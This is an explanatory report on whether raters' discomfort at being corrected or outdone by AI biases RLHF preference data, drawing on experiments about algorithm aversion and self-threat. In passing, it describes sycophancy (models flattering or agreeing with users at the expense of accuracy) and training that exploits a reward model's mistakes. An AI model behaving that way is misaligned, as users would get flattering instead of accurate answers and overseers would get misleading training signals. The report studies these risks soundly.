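# Does human discomfort with superior machine competence bias the preference data used to train AI?

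## How raters' choices train a model, and what the suspected bias is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater sees two or more answers to the same question and picks the best. The developer gathers many such choices, called preference data, and trains the model to produce the kind of answers raters chose. Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, and RLHF has done much to turn them into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions.

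Raters' choices reflect more than the quality of the answers. The suspected bias is that raters mark down an answer that shows them to be wrong or ignorant, even when they can see that it is the better one. A model trained on such choices would learn that exposing people's mistakes or ignorance lowers its reward. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect all the way from the rater's reaction to the trained model's behaviour, so the case for it relies on evidence about the separate steps.

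### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually begin with a model they have already trained on example answers. Good examples are expensive, and a single correct level of politeness or caution is hard to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The developer therefore collects comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The comparison includes the question, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reason. The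 rater may have preferred GPT-4's answer because it was more up to date, longer or more cautious.

Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The researchers still reduced each judgement to a win or a loss before training on it.

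Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Engineers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

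P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so B should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73, since only the difference matters.

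Training reverses this calculation to infer the scores from the choices. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If raters chose B in 73 of 100 comparisons of this sort, the reward model should score B about 1 point higher than the alternative.

Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this process can find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. They maximise

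average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. β is the optimisation pressure. When it is small, the penalty keeps the model almost unchanged, and increasing it lets training push the model harder towards high-reward answers. (Liu and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as τ, which equals 1/β here.) Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so a bias in the comparisons can affect the trained model there too.

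### Who does the rating

Lambert reports that paid professionals generate the preference datasets for the most popular language models. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and delivery typically takes about six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases.

Many of these workers are now specialists. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to judge models' answers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees taking on extra work and recent graduates with advanced degrees. It is hard to guess how the suspected bias would affect such people's choices.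 Experts are less likely to be proved wrong in their own field, but they may mind more when they are.

Ordinary users rate answers too. Many chat applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that some developers train on these choices while others use them only to compare models. Anthropic's notice on model training lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its sources of training data. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena preferences are also available as a public dataset that developers can use.

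Whether the rater wrote the prompt matters for the suspected bias. In author-coupled labelling, the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as when a user clicks thumbs down on a reply or a visitor votes on Arena. Paid raters may or may not write the prompts they judge. In Anthropic's early interface, workers held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies to their own messages.

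In independent labelling, someone other than the user judges the chatbot's responses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the people who train AI models, follows a former freelance journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT. In one of her jobs for Mercor, she graded chatbots' tone and how well they followed instructions in conversations with real users. Many of these users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Any mistakes the chatbots corrected in those conversations were the users' rather than hers.

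Lambert treats it as an open research question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, and credits John Schulman, the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, with inspiring the question. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Splitting the two roles makes comparisons over several turns impractical, because a conversation has to carry on in real time and the person talking to the model could not choose between its replies. Lambert gives no measurement of how much who labels the answers changes the ratings.

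### How far developers still rely on human comparisons

Developers have two main substitutes for human comparisons. In AI feedback, a model judges the responses. Anthropic, for example, has given its Claude models a "constitution" of written principles, one of which reads "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". With automatically checked rewards, a program tests the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution.

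Lambert writes that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and the developers' 2026 disclosures do not reveal it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but gives no proportions. It describes the aim of the later stages of training as behaviour that fits the constitution. Another Anthropic document, undated, states that human trainers review Claude's responses during training and reinforce the better ones.

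Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is more explicit. It lists human-preference data, instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data as part of post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Google also trains its models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT, synthetic data and material that OpenAI created with experienced professionals, but it doesn't mention preference comparisons. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them, because comparisons could fall under several of those headings. The passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* is equally broad, referring to information that users, human trainers and researchers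 "provide or generate".

Demand for human judgement is growing, but a good part of the money now goes to work other than comparisons. 茄子, citing The Information, reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs and the model can improve by trial and error. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in fields that lack such a test. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports a similar move in the data industry, from labelling towards tasks, simulated environments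 and automatic verifiers.

Teams with smaller budgets often buy no new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used a ready-made reward model to score every answer. It took its prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset, but did not use that dataset's human choices in the reinforcement learning. Any preferences that went into the reward model could still reach the new model through the scores.

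Anthropic and Google therefore still use human comparisons as one of several training signals, in unknown proportions. A rater's discomfort can have little effect in mathematics and programming when a program checks the answers. It can have more effect in open conversation, where a person may hold a mistaken belief and someone has to judge how well the reply dealt with it.

### An example: old window glass

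Suppose a user asks how fast old window glass flows. Window glass does not flow measurably at room temperature, but a popular myth holds that it is a very slow liquid and that this is why old panes are often thicker at the bottom. The unevenness actually comes from the glassmaking methods of the time. Answer A accepts the myth and describes an extremely slow flow that thickens the lower edge over a few centuries. Answer B corrects the myth and explains the real cause of the unevenness. B is the better answer, but the user, who is also the rater, picks A.

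One such choice means little, but suppose that 73 raters in 100 would choose B on its quality alone and only 62 do. The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.5 instead of 1. The recorded choices don't show why the gap is smaller, and there are at least five possible reasons.

1. The rater dislikes machines. Someone in Katya's position, who lost work to ChatGPT and then took a job training its successors or rivals, might well resent them. But a machine wrote both answers, so a general dislike lowers both scores equally and leaves the gap as it was. It can hurt B only if B strikes the rater as more machine-like than A, or if the competing answer comes from a person.

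2. The rater sincerely believes that B is wrong. Perhaps a teacher once told them about flowing glass, and B looks like a chatbot's blunder. Choosing A is then an honest mistake, which a trustworthy reference might put right.

3. The rater dislikes contradiction, whatever the subject. The same person would mark down an answer that disputed their taste in films, where there is no fact to be wrong about.

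4. The rater feels shown up. They read B, realise or suspect that it is right, and feel foolish for having asked. A spares them that.

5. The rater objects to B's tone or length. B might open with a small lecture on common misconceptions, or spend three paragraphs on what A covers in one. A politer or shorter version of the same correction would have won.

Length can also work in B's favour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that reward models tend to reward longer answers even when they are no better, and suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may default to the longer answer. A test that doesn't control for length could therefore hide a real bias against corrections as easily as produce a false one.

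The exposure penalty is the preference an answer loses because it shows the rater to be wrong or less able, beyond what it loses for its quality, its tone or the disagreement itself. A rater who is certain that answer B is mistaken does not feel shown up by it, so the penalty requires at least a suspicion that B is right. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a rater who feels foolish has a motive to decide that B is wrong, and would then sincerely report disbelief.

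Shah and colleagues list documented human biases that could influence raters: primacy and recency effects (giving extra weight to whatever comes first or last), egocentric bias, self-enhancement bias, acquiescence bias (a readiness to agree), risk aversion and myopia. They suggest that egocentric bias, the habit of treating one's own view as the standard, might lead raters to endorse answers that match their beliefs, and so produce reward models that favour sycophancy. That would cover a rater who finds B unconvincing or disagreeable. Self-enhancement bias, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light, is closer to the exposure penalty, but Shah and colleagues do not explain how it would affect a comparison, and they did not test it. Their list is evidence that safety researchers find such a bias plausible, but not that it occurs.

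### Correcting the rater, and merely knowing more

An answer can show a rater up by correcting them, as B does, or by displaying knowledge they lack. For example, a user might ask why old window panes are uneven, a question with no false premise. One answer says briefly that the glassmaking methods of the time produced uneven sheets. Another describes how glassmakers spun molten glass into a disc and cut panes from it, then uses viscosity and the glass transition to explain why glass is rigid. The second answer may leave the rater feeling out of their depth, even though they have made no mistake.

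A bias against more knowledgeable answers would be harder to identify than a bias against corrections. Raters can reject a long technical answer because it is hard to follow or because the user wanted one sentence. Those are fair complaints about quality, so a study would have to account for them before attributing the rejection to discomfort with the model's competence.

The labelling arrangement should also matter more for corrections than for answers that merely display superior knowledge. Under author-coupled labelling, B corrects the person who will judge it. An independent rater is reading about a stranger's mistake and has no reason to be embarrassed by it, although one who has always believed the myth may still feel uncomfortable. Using an independent rater offers less protection when an answer only displays superior knowledge, because any rater, even a well-paid expert, can see an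 answer that they could not have written.

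## Whether people distrust or defer to machine judgement

Psychologists have long studied how people treat machine judgements. In a typical experiment, someone makes a forecast or estimate, and the researchers see whether that person will use a computer's answer instead. Some experiments found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. Others found algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

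Aversion could explain the exposure penalty, since someone who dislikes machine judgement might particularly dislike a machine that corrects them. The older experiments are limited evidence for this because "algorithm" in them usually means a statistical formula that outputs a number, unlike a chatbot explaining why old window panes are uneven. The experiments also mostly compare a machine with a person, whereas preference data usually compares one machine's answer with another's.

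### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules did better than human judges. Many people still prefer the human judge. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that this is because people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. A driver who chooses a slow detour will probably excuse the mistake, but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

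The researchers ran five studies. In Study 1, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast each one's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then had to make ten more forecasts, but first they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus for all ten. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

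What people saw before making this choice depended on which of four groups the researchers had randomly put them in:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true result.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw their own forecast, the model's and the truth each time.

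The other studies varied the task, the payment and the alternative to the model. In Study 4, the alternative was a participant from Study 1, and people saw exactly what that participant had seen.

| Study | People | Forecast | The model's rival | Fall in the share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' success | The participant | About 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Students' success | The participant | No comparison group |
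| 3a | 410 | US states' rank by airline passengers | The participant | About 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states' rank by airline passengers | The participant | About 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Students' success | Another person | About 23 points |

The last column compares the model-and-human group with the people who never saw the model perform. The figures are percentage-point estimates calculated from the chi-squared tests that Dietvorst and colleagues report. In Study 2, they put everyone in the model-and-human group to test whether the reluctance to use the model depended on the payment rule. It persisted under all three rules, but was strongest when forecasts only had to fall within 20 percentiles of the truth. People were more confident in their own forecasts when the target was that easy.

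Rejecting the model cost people money because its forecasts were more accurate. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in those about airline passengers. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for the participants' own. In the model-and-human groups, 83% of people had watched the model beat the human. Even those who had seen this chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

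Researchers often cite the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that this misreads it. Before seeing any results, the original paper's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent between it and the human. Seeing the model err made them averse to it.

Part of the problem was that people expected too much. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it managed 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, when people managed about 2. Those who tried the task lowered their expectations of themselves to about 8, but they were not significantly less likely to bet on their own forecasts. They seem to have known that they were poor forecasters, but to have held errors against the model more than against themselves.

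Comparing the four groups also gives a rough check on whether people turned against the model because it beat them. People in the model group had made no forecasts, so the model could not have beaten them. In Study 1 their confidence in it averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63 in the model-and-human group and just over 3 in the two groups that had not seen it perform. Watching the model outdo them therefore did not lower people's confidence in it any more than watching it make mistakes. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not ask how anyone felt about losing, but it counts somewhat against hurt pride as the main explanation.

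However, people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts (Study 4) than when it was their own (Study 1). Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, but they warn that comparisons across separate experiments need caution. Ordinary overconfidence in their own forecasts would produce the same pattern.

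"Aversion" may also be the wrong word. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo notes that it implies an emotion, and that a person can consistently choose Thai food over Indian without being averse to Indian food. People may simply believe that their own way of combining the facts is better. The participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. Someone who believes this can reasonably take a model's error as proof that the model is bad, but expect a person who makes an error to do better next time.

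Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people may choose human forecasts for a reason other than dislike of algorithms. Human forecasts vary more, so they seem to offer a better chance of a near-perfect result, along with a greater risk of a terrible one. This explanation doesn't fit well with the 2015 data, in which every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, but it may apply better to less predictable tasks. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists other possible causes, including a wish for agency and control, moral or emotional qualms, and a belief that people have unique skills. A preference for human judgement therefore doesn't show that anyone felt uncomfortable.

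### Taking an algorithm's advice

Logg and colleagues asked a different question: whether people give the same advice more or less weight when they think an algorithm produced it. Their participants made an estimate, received some advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

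A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163 pounds. If they change their estimate to 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. If they change it only to 149, the weight is 0.30.

In Experiment 1A, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who thought it came from participants in an earlier experiment gave it 0.30. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged earlier participants' guesses.

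People also preferred the algorithm's advice in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. When they forecast the chart positions of songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from other people. When they predicted whether a man or woman would be attracted to a particular stranger, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to show algorithm aversion by giving human advice about 0.14 more weight, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

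People who favour an algorithm's advice don't necessarily follow it blindly. In a further experiment with 671 people, some heard that their advice came from one randomly chosen participant, and others that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314. The algorithm's advice deserved nearly full weight, since an average of that many guesses is much more reliable than one person's. People gave it a weight of 0.34, against 0.24 for the single participant's advice, so they preferred the algorithm to another person but still trusted themselves too much.

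Experiment 3 examined this attachment to one's own judgement. The researchers used the airline passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues and its control condition, in which participants see no results before choosing. Some of the 403 participants chose between the model's estimate and another person's, and 88% took the model's. Others chose between the model's estimate and their own, and 66% took the model's.

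People were therefore less drawn to the model when the alternative was their own judgement, perhaps only because they were overconfident. Their confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of 5, while their confidence in the human forecaster averaged 2.53 when this was a stranger and 2.86 when it was themselves. They chose before making an estimate or seeing the model's, so the experiment could not test whether people reject an answer because it shows them to be wrong.

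Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that people doing the same task both favoured an algorithm's advice and were intolerant of its errors. Across three experiments, about 1,500 people counted the people in photographs of crowds. They were told that the advice they received was either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, where all the advice was correct, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the average guess on easy photographs, and the difference was slightly larger on hard ones.

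In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the true number. People reduced the weight they gave this bad advice by about 0.11 when it was labelled as coming from a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues thus found that people punished machine error more harshly, as Dietvorst and colleagues had proposed, even though these people generally preferred the machine's advice. The extra penalty was small, about 0.035.

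Most people who rate chatbots have probably seen one make a mistake, so they are unlikely to be as optimistic as a control group that hasn't. They have probably also seen chatbots answer questions they couldn't answer themselves. It is hard to predict whether they will start out trusting or suspicious, and the experiments give reason to expect both.

### Experts who resist and laypeople who defer

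A rater's expertise may matter as much as the machine's reputation. In their Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

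The laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made their forecasts less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible outcome and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The laypeople were more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

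That result comes from three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12% chance to the cyber sanctions, which happened. The professionals were also older than the laypeople and nearly all men, so expertise wasn't the only difference between the groups. But other studies have found similar results. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people with more knowledge of a subject relied less on a statistical rule and performed worse. Logg and colleagues cite another in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

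Such resistance may arise because expertise closes people's minds. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, call this earned dogmatism. They hypothesize that people who feel expert become more closed-minded because society allows experts to be fairly dogmatic. In one of the experiments, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, people read about a man with a closed-minded approach to politics and found it more acceptable when he was an expert.

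This supports the claim about social permission, but it concerns how people judge someone else's dogmatism. The evidence that feeling expert makes people more dogmatic themselves is weaker. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the original experiments in 2018 and found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. Earned dogmatism may therefore explain the security professionals' behaviour, but this has not been established. They may instead have assumed, from years of experience, that they knew more than whoever was advising them.

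For laypeople, the risk is often that they defer too much. Logg and colleagues note that people take more advice when researchers draw attention to the adviser's expertise, and a chatbot can sound like an expert on almost anything. A layperson comparing two answers about the glass transition might accept whichever sounds more authoritative, while a physicist might reject a correct answer because it contradicts something they have taught for 20 years.

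If the lawyers, doctors and other specialists who rate answers behave like the security professionals, they could mark down a valid correction because they trust their own opinion more, without feeling embarrassed. This honest mistake would look the same as an exposure penalty in the preference data.

### Judging and checking a chatbot's answers

Raters usually read an answer and decide whether it is good. The task in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) is closer to this than revising a number after receiving advice. In the study, 349 people in the United Kingdom marked answers to five economics questions as correct or incorrect, earning £0.50 for every right verdict. Some were told that economists had supplied the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and a control group was told nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Half the participants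 received questions with clear mathematical solutions, and half received questions that called for more judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing shortage.

Antoniou scored each person by subtracting the number of answers they marked incorrect from the number they marked correct. On questions that called for judgement, answers scored 0.26 higher when labelled as economists' work than when labelled as chatbots' work. On mathematical questions, answers scored 0.12 lower when labelled as economists' work. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence of aversion.

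It doesn't rule out a modest one either. The score has a 10-point range and covers five answers, so changing one answer from incorrect to correct raises it by 2. Allowing for sampling error, the result for the questions of judgement is consistent with anything from a 4-percentage-point advantage for chatbots to a 9-point advantage for economists in the share of answers marked correct. Antoniou estimates that the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect. The economists may also have been a weak comparison, if the public doesn't trust economists very much.

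In the control group, telling people that an answer to a mathematical question came from an economist or a chatbot raised the share of answers they marked correct by a similar amount, 10 to 12 percentage points. The chatbot's name seems to have added some authority to an answer. Antoniou had not predicted this effect, and it did not appear on the questions that called for judgement.

Antoniou also provides a useful way to separate two things that people often run together under the name of aversion. Someone might mark down a machine's answer because they expect machines to be less able, or because they dislike approving a machine's work even when it is good. In slightly simplified notation, the advantage of a human's answer over an equally good machine's answer is

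w × (expected human ability − expected machine ability) + (dislike of machine work − dislike of human work)

Here w is the weight that the evaluator puts on prior expectations. If the evaluator cannot tell whether an answer is good, w is close to 1 and the source's reputation matters a great deal. As quality becomes easier to see, w falls towards 0 and expectations stop mattering, but any dislike remains. A bias against machines that persists when quality is obvious is therefore evidence of dislike, while one that disappears is evidence of low expectations. Antoniou found no bias to explain in this way. Low expectations could in principle have cancelled out a liking for machine work, or high expectations a dislike of it, but there was no sign of that in the data.

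Other experiments have found that people accept chatbots' answers too readily, a form of automation bias. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each person got three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants it was the Anopheles mosquito, which is not a single animal. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

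People did not always check the chatbot's answers when they could. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended much more on the person than on the question. People who said they trusted chatbots checked less and were more likely to agree with both wrong and right answers, so whether trust helped them depended on the quality of the chatbot. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the trust some people reported may have reflected how well the chatbot seemed to have done.

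Tone may also have mattered. Half the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants, though the estimate is imprecise. Across right and wrong answers together, the effect of warmth was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, people could prefer a friendly answer that accepts the window glass myth to a blunt one that corrects it, even if the correction doesn't make them feel shown up, because they may find the friendly answer easier to believe.

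Yazan and colleagues also found that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when it was right. They often misjudged which questions were hard for it, and those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. The experiment used questions that chatbots of the time tended to get wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often people are misled in everyday use. However, some people deferred to the chatbot and others dismissed it on the same questions.

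### Why a general dislike cancels out

Suppose that raters do dislike machines after all. Let a and b be the scores that answers A and B deserve on their quality, and suppose that a rater takes the same amount, c, off anything a machine wrote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the rater prefers A to B is

σ((a − c) − (b − c)) = σ(a − b)

The dislike cancels out because it lowers the scores of both answers equally. In the window glass example, taking half a point or even 5 points off both answers leaves B 1 point ahead, so it still wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Algorithm appreciation corresponds to a negative c, so a general fondness for machines cancels out too. In Antoniou's terms, two answers from equally trusted machines have the same expected ability and attract the same dislike.

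The penalty for machine authorship doesn't cancel out when raters compare a machine's answer with a person's. If the machine's answer deserves a score of 2, the person's deserves 1, and raters take a point off for machine authorship, the machine's answer wins 50 comparisons in 100 instead of 73. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour whatever features make an answer seem human. Dietvorst and colleagues studied this kind of comparison, which is why a general attitude to machines could affect their results so strongly.

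Dislike of machines also affects ratings of single answers. A rater who would give an answer 6 out of 7 if a person had written it might give it 5 if a machine had, and a developer who keeps only answers rated 6 or higher would then discard a good answer. Mixing machine answers with human ones causes trouble too. But if every rated answer comes from a machine and the dislike lowers every reward by the same amount, reinforcement learning would still favour the same answers, because the average reward falls by that amount whatever the model does.

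All this assumes that the dislike is constant. If a rater takes c_A off answer A and c_B off answer B, the chance of preferring B becomes

σ((b − c_B) − (a − c_A)) = σ((b − a) − (c_B − c_A))

The exposure penalty, if it exists, is a difference in how much people mark down two machine answers, so it remains when the answers are compared. Experiments on algorithm aversion estimate how much people mark down machines in general. They don't measure whether people mark down one machine's answer more than another's for correcting them.

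Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tolerate errors less from machines than from other people. A rater who mistakes B's correction for a chatbot's blunder could therefore punish B more harshly than a person who had made the same supposed mistake. Resentment of machines could also make raters careless. If a third of them clicked at random, B's share would fall from 73 percent to about 65, but so would the share of any other answer that started at 73 percent, whether or not it corrected anyone.

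Evidence of algorithm aversion or appreciation therefore cannot show whether the exposure penalty exists. For example, raters might add a quarter of a point to A because it is a machine's work and take a quarter of a point off B for the same reason. On average they would have no bias against machines, but B, the correction, would still lose half a point relative to A.

Trust in machines might even increase the exposure penalty, since a rater who trusts chatbots has more reason to suspect that B is right about the glass, and so more reason to feel foolish. Whether such raters do feel that their sense of competence is threatened, and then penalize the machine for it, depends on how they react to being outdone or corrected.

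## How people react when a machine outperforms, helps or criticises them

A rater who realises that answer B is right about window glass may feel foolish and choose it anyway. The exposure penalty occurs only if the rater compares their own knowledge with the knowledge in the answer, the comparison threatens their view of themselves as competent, and they defend that view by voting against B. Psychologists worked out this sequence by studying how people compare themselves with other people, and have more recently studied how people compare themselves with machines.

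### From comparison to defence

Two theories from 1988 underlie most of this research. According to Abraham Tesser's theory of self-evaluation maintenance, someone else's success hurts most when that person is close to us and excels at something that matters to our self-image. A keen chess player may be proud of a sister who wins piano competitions, but dismayed if she starts winning at chess. People can protect themselves by drawing away from the rival, deciding that the skill matters less to them, or closing the gap, either by practising or by hindering the rival.

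Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory holds that people have a general need to see themselves as good and capable. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, use it to explain why unrequested help can feel threatening. Such help can suggest that the recipient can't manage alone, and the recipient may respond by refusing it or thinking less of the helper. Reminding people of something else they value about themselves can make them less defensive, and researchers use such reminders as an experimental treatment.

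How raters defend themselves against a threat affects which answer they pick. A rater who belittles B, or wants to get away from it, will pick A, but one who reacts by reading about glassmaking, or by deciding that they never cared about windows, can still pick B. Evidence that people feel threatened therefore does not by itself show that they choose the worse answer.

It isn't obvious that a machine can be a rival in Tesser's sense, either. Few people feel diminished by a calculator.

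### Losing to a machine

In *Who's Better?*, Yaar and Erel (2025) tested whether people compare themselves with a robot that is merely working nearby. They asked 66 students to search ten cardboard cubes for certain symbols while a robotic dog searched the same cubes for different ones. A hidden researcher controlled the dog so that it finished before, after or at the same time as the student.

The students did compare themselves with the robot dog. Those who lost to it reported lower self-esteem than those who tied or won, and they counted their symbols less accurately than those who won. Of the 18 losing students who talked about their feelings in interviews, 14 described mostly negative ones, such as stress and self-doubt, while four said the dog had motivated them. Students who tied with the dog had about as much self-esteem as those who beat it. Yaar and Erel suggest that the students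 who tied had expected a robot to win, and so were pleased to keep up. If so, expecting a machine to be better did not protect the losing students' self-esteem.

A general dislike of robots can't explain these differences, because all three groups worked beside the same robot. This makes the experiment more relevant to preference data than a comparison between a machine and a person. But although the losing students felt worse about themselves, Yaar and Erel found no significant differences between the groups in how they rated the dog's warmth, its competence or the discomfort it caused them. With only 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on these ratings.

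By contrast, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness To Collaborate* that people were less willing to work with a machine that had beaten them. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy describes the experiment in HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025). The 797 participants imagined that they had just finished a poker tournament against either a person or an AI, and had done either as well as their opponent or worse. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated.

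Participants preferred working with an AI to working with a person, whatever the poker result. But they trusted an AI less if it had beaten them. They had less faith in its goodwill and integrity, and even thought it less competent. Poker rewards bluffing, which might explain some of the doubts about integrity. It is harder to see why winning would make an AI seem less competent, unless people were belittling it. Graf-Vlachy attributes the loss of trust to emotions such as envy and self-doubt. The loss of trust is the clearest sign in these experiments of a defensive reaction that could lower a machine's ratings, although the participants only imagined losing and had no work by the AI to judge.

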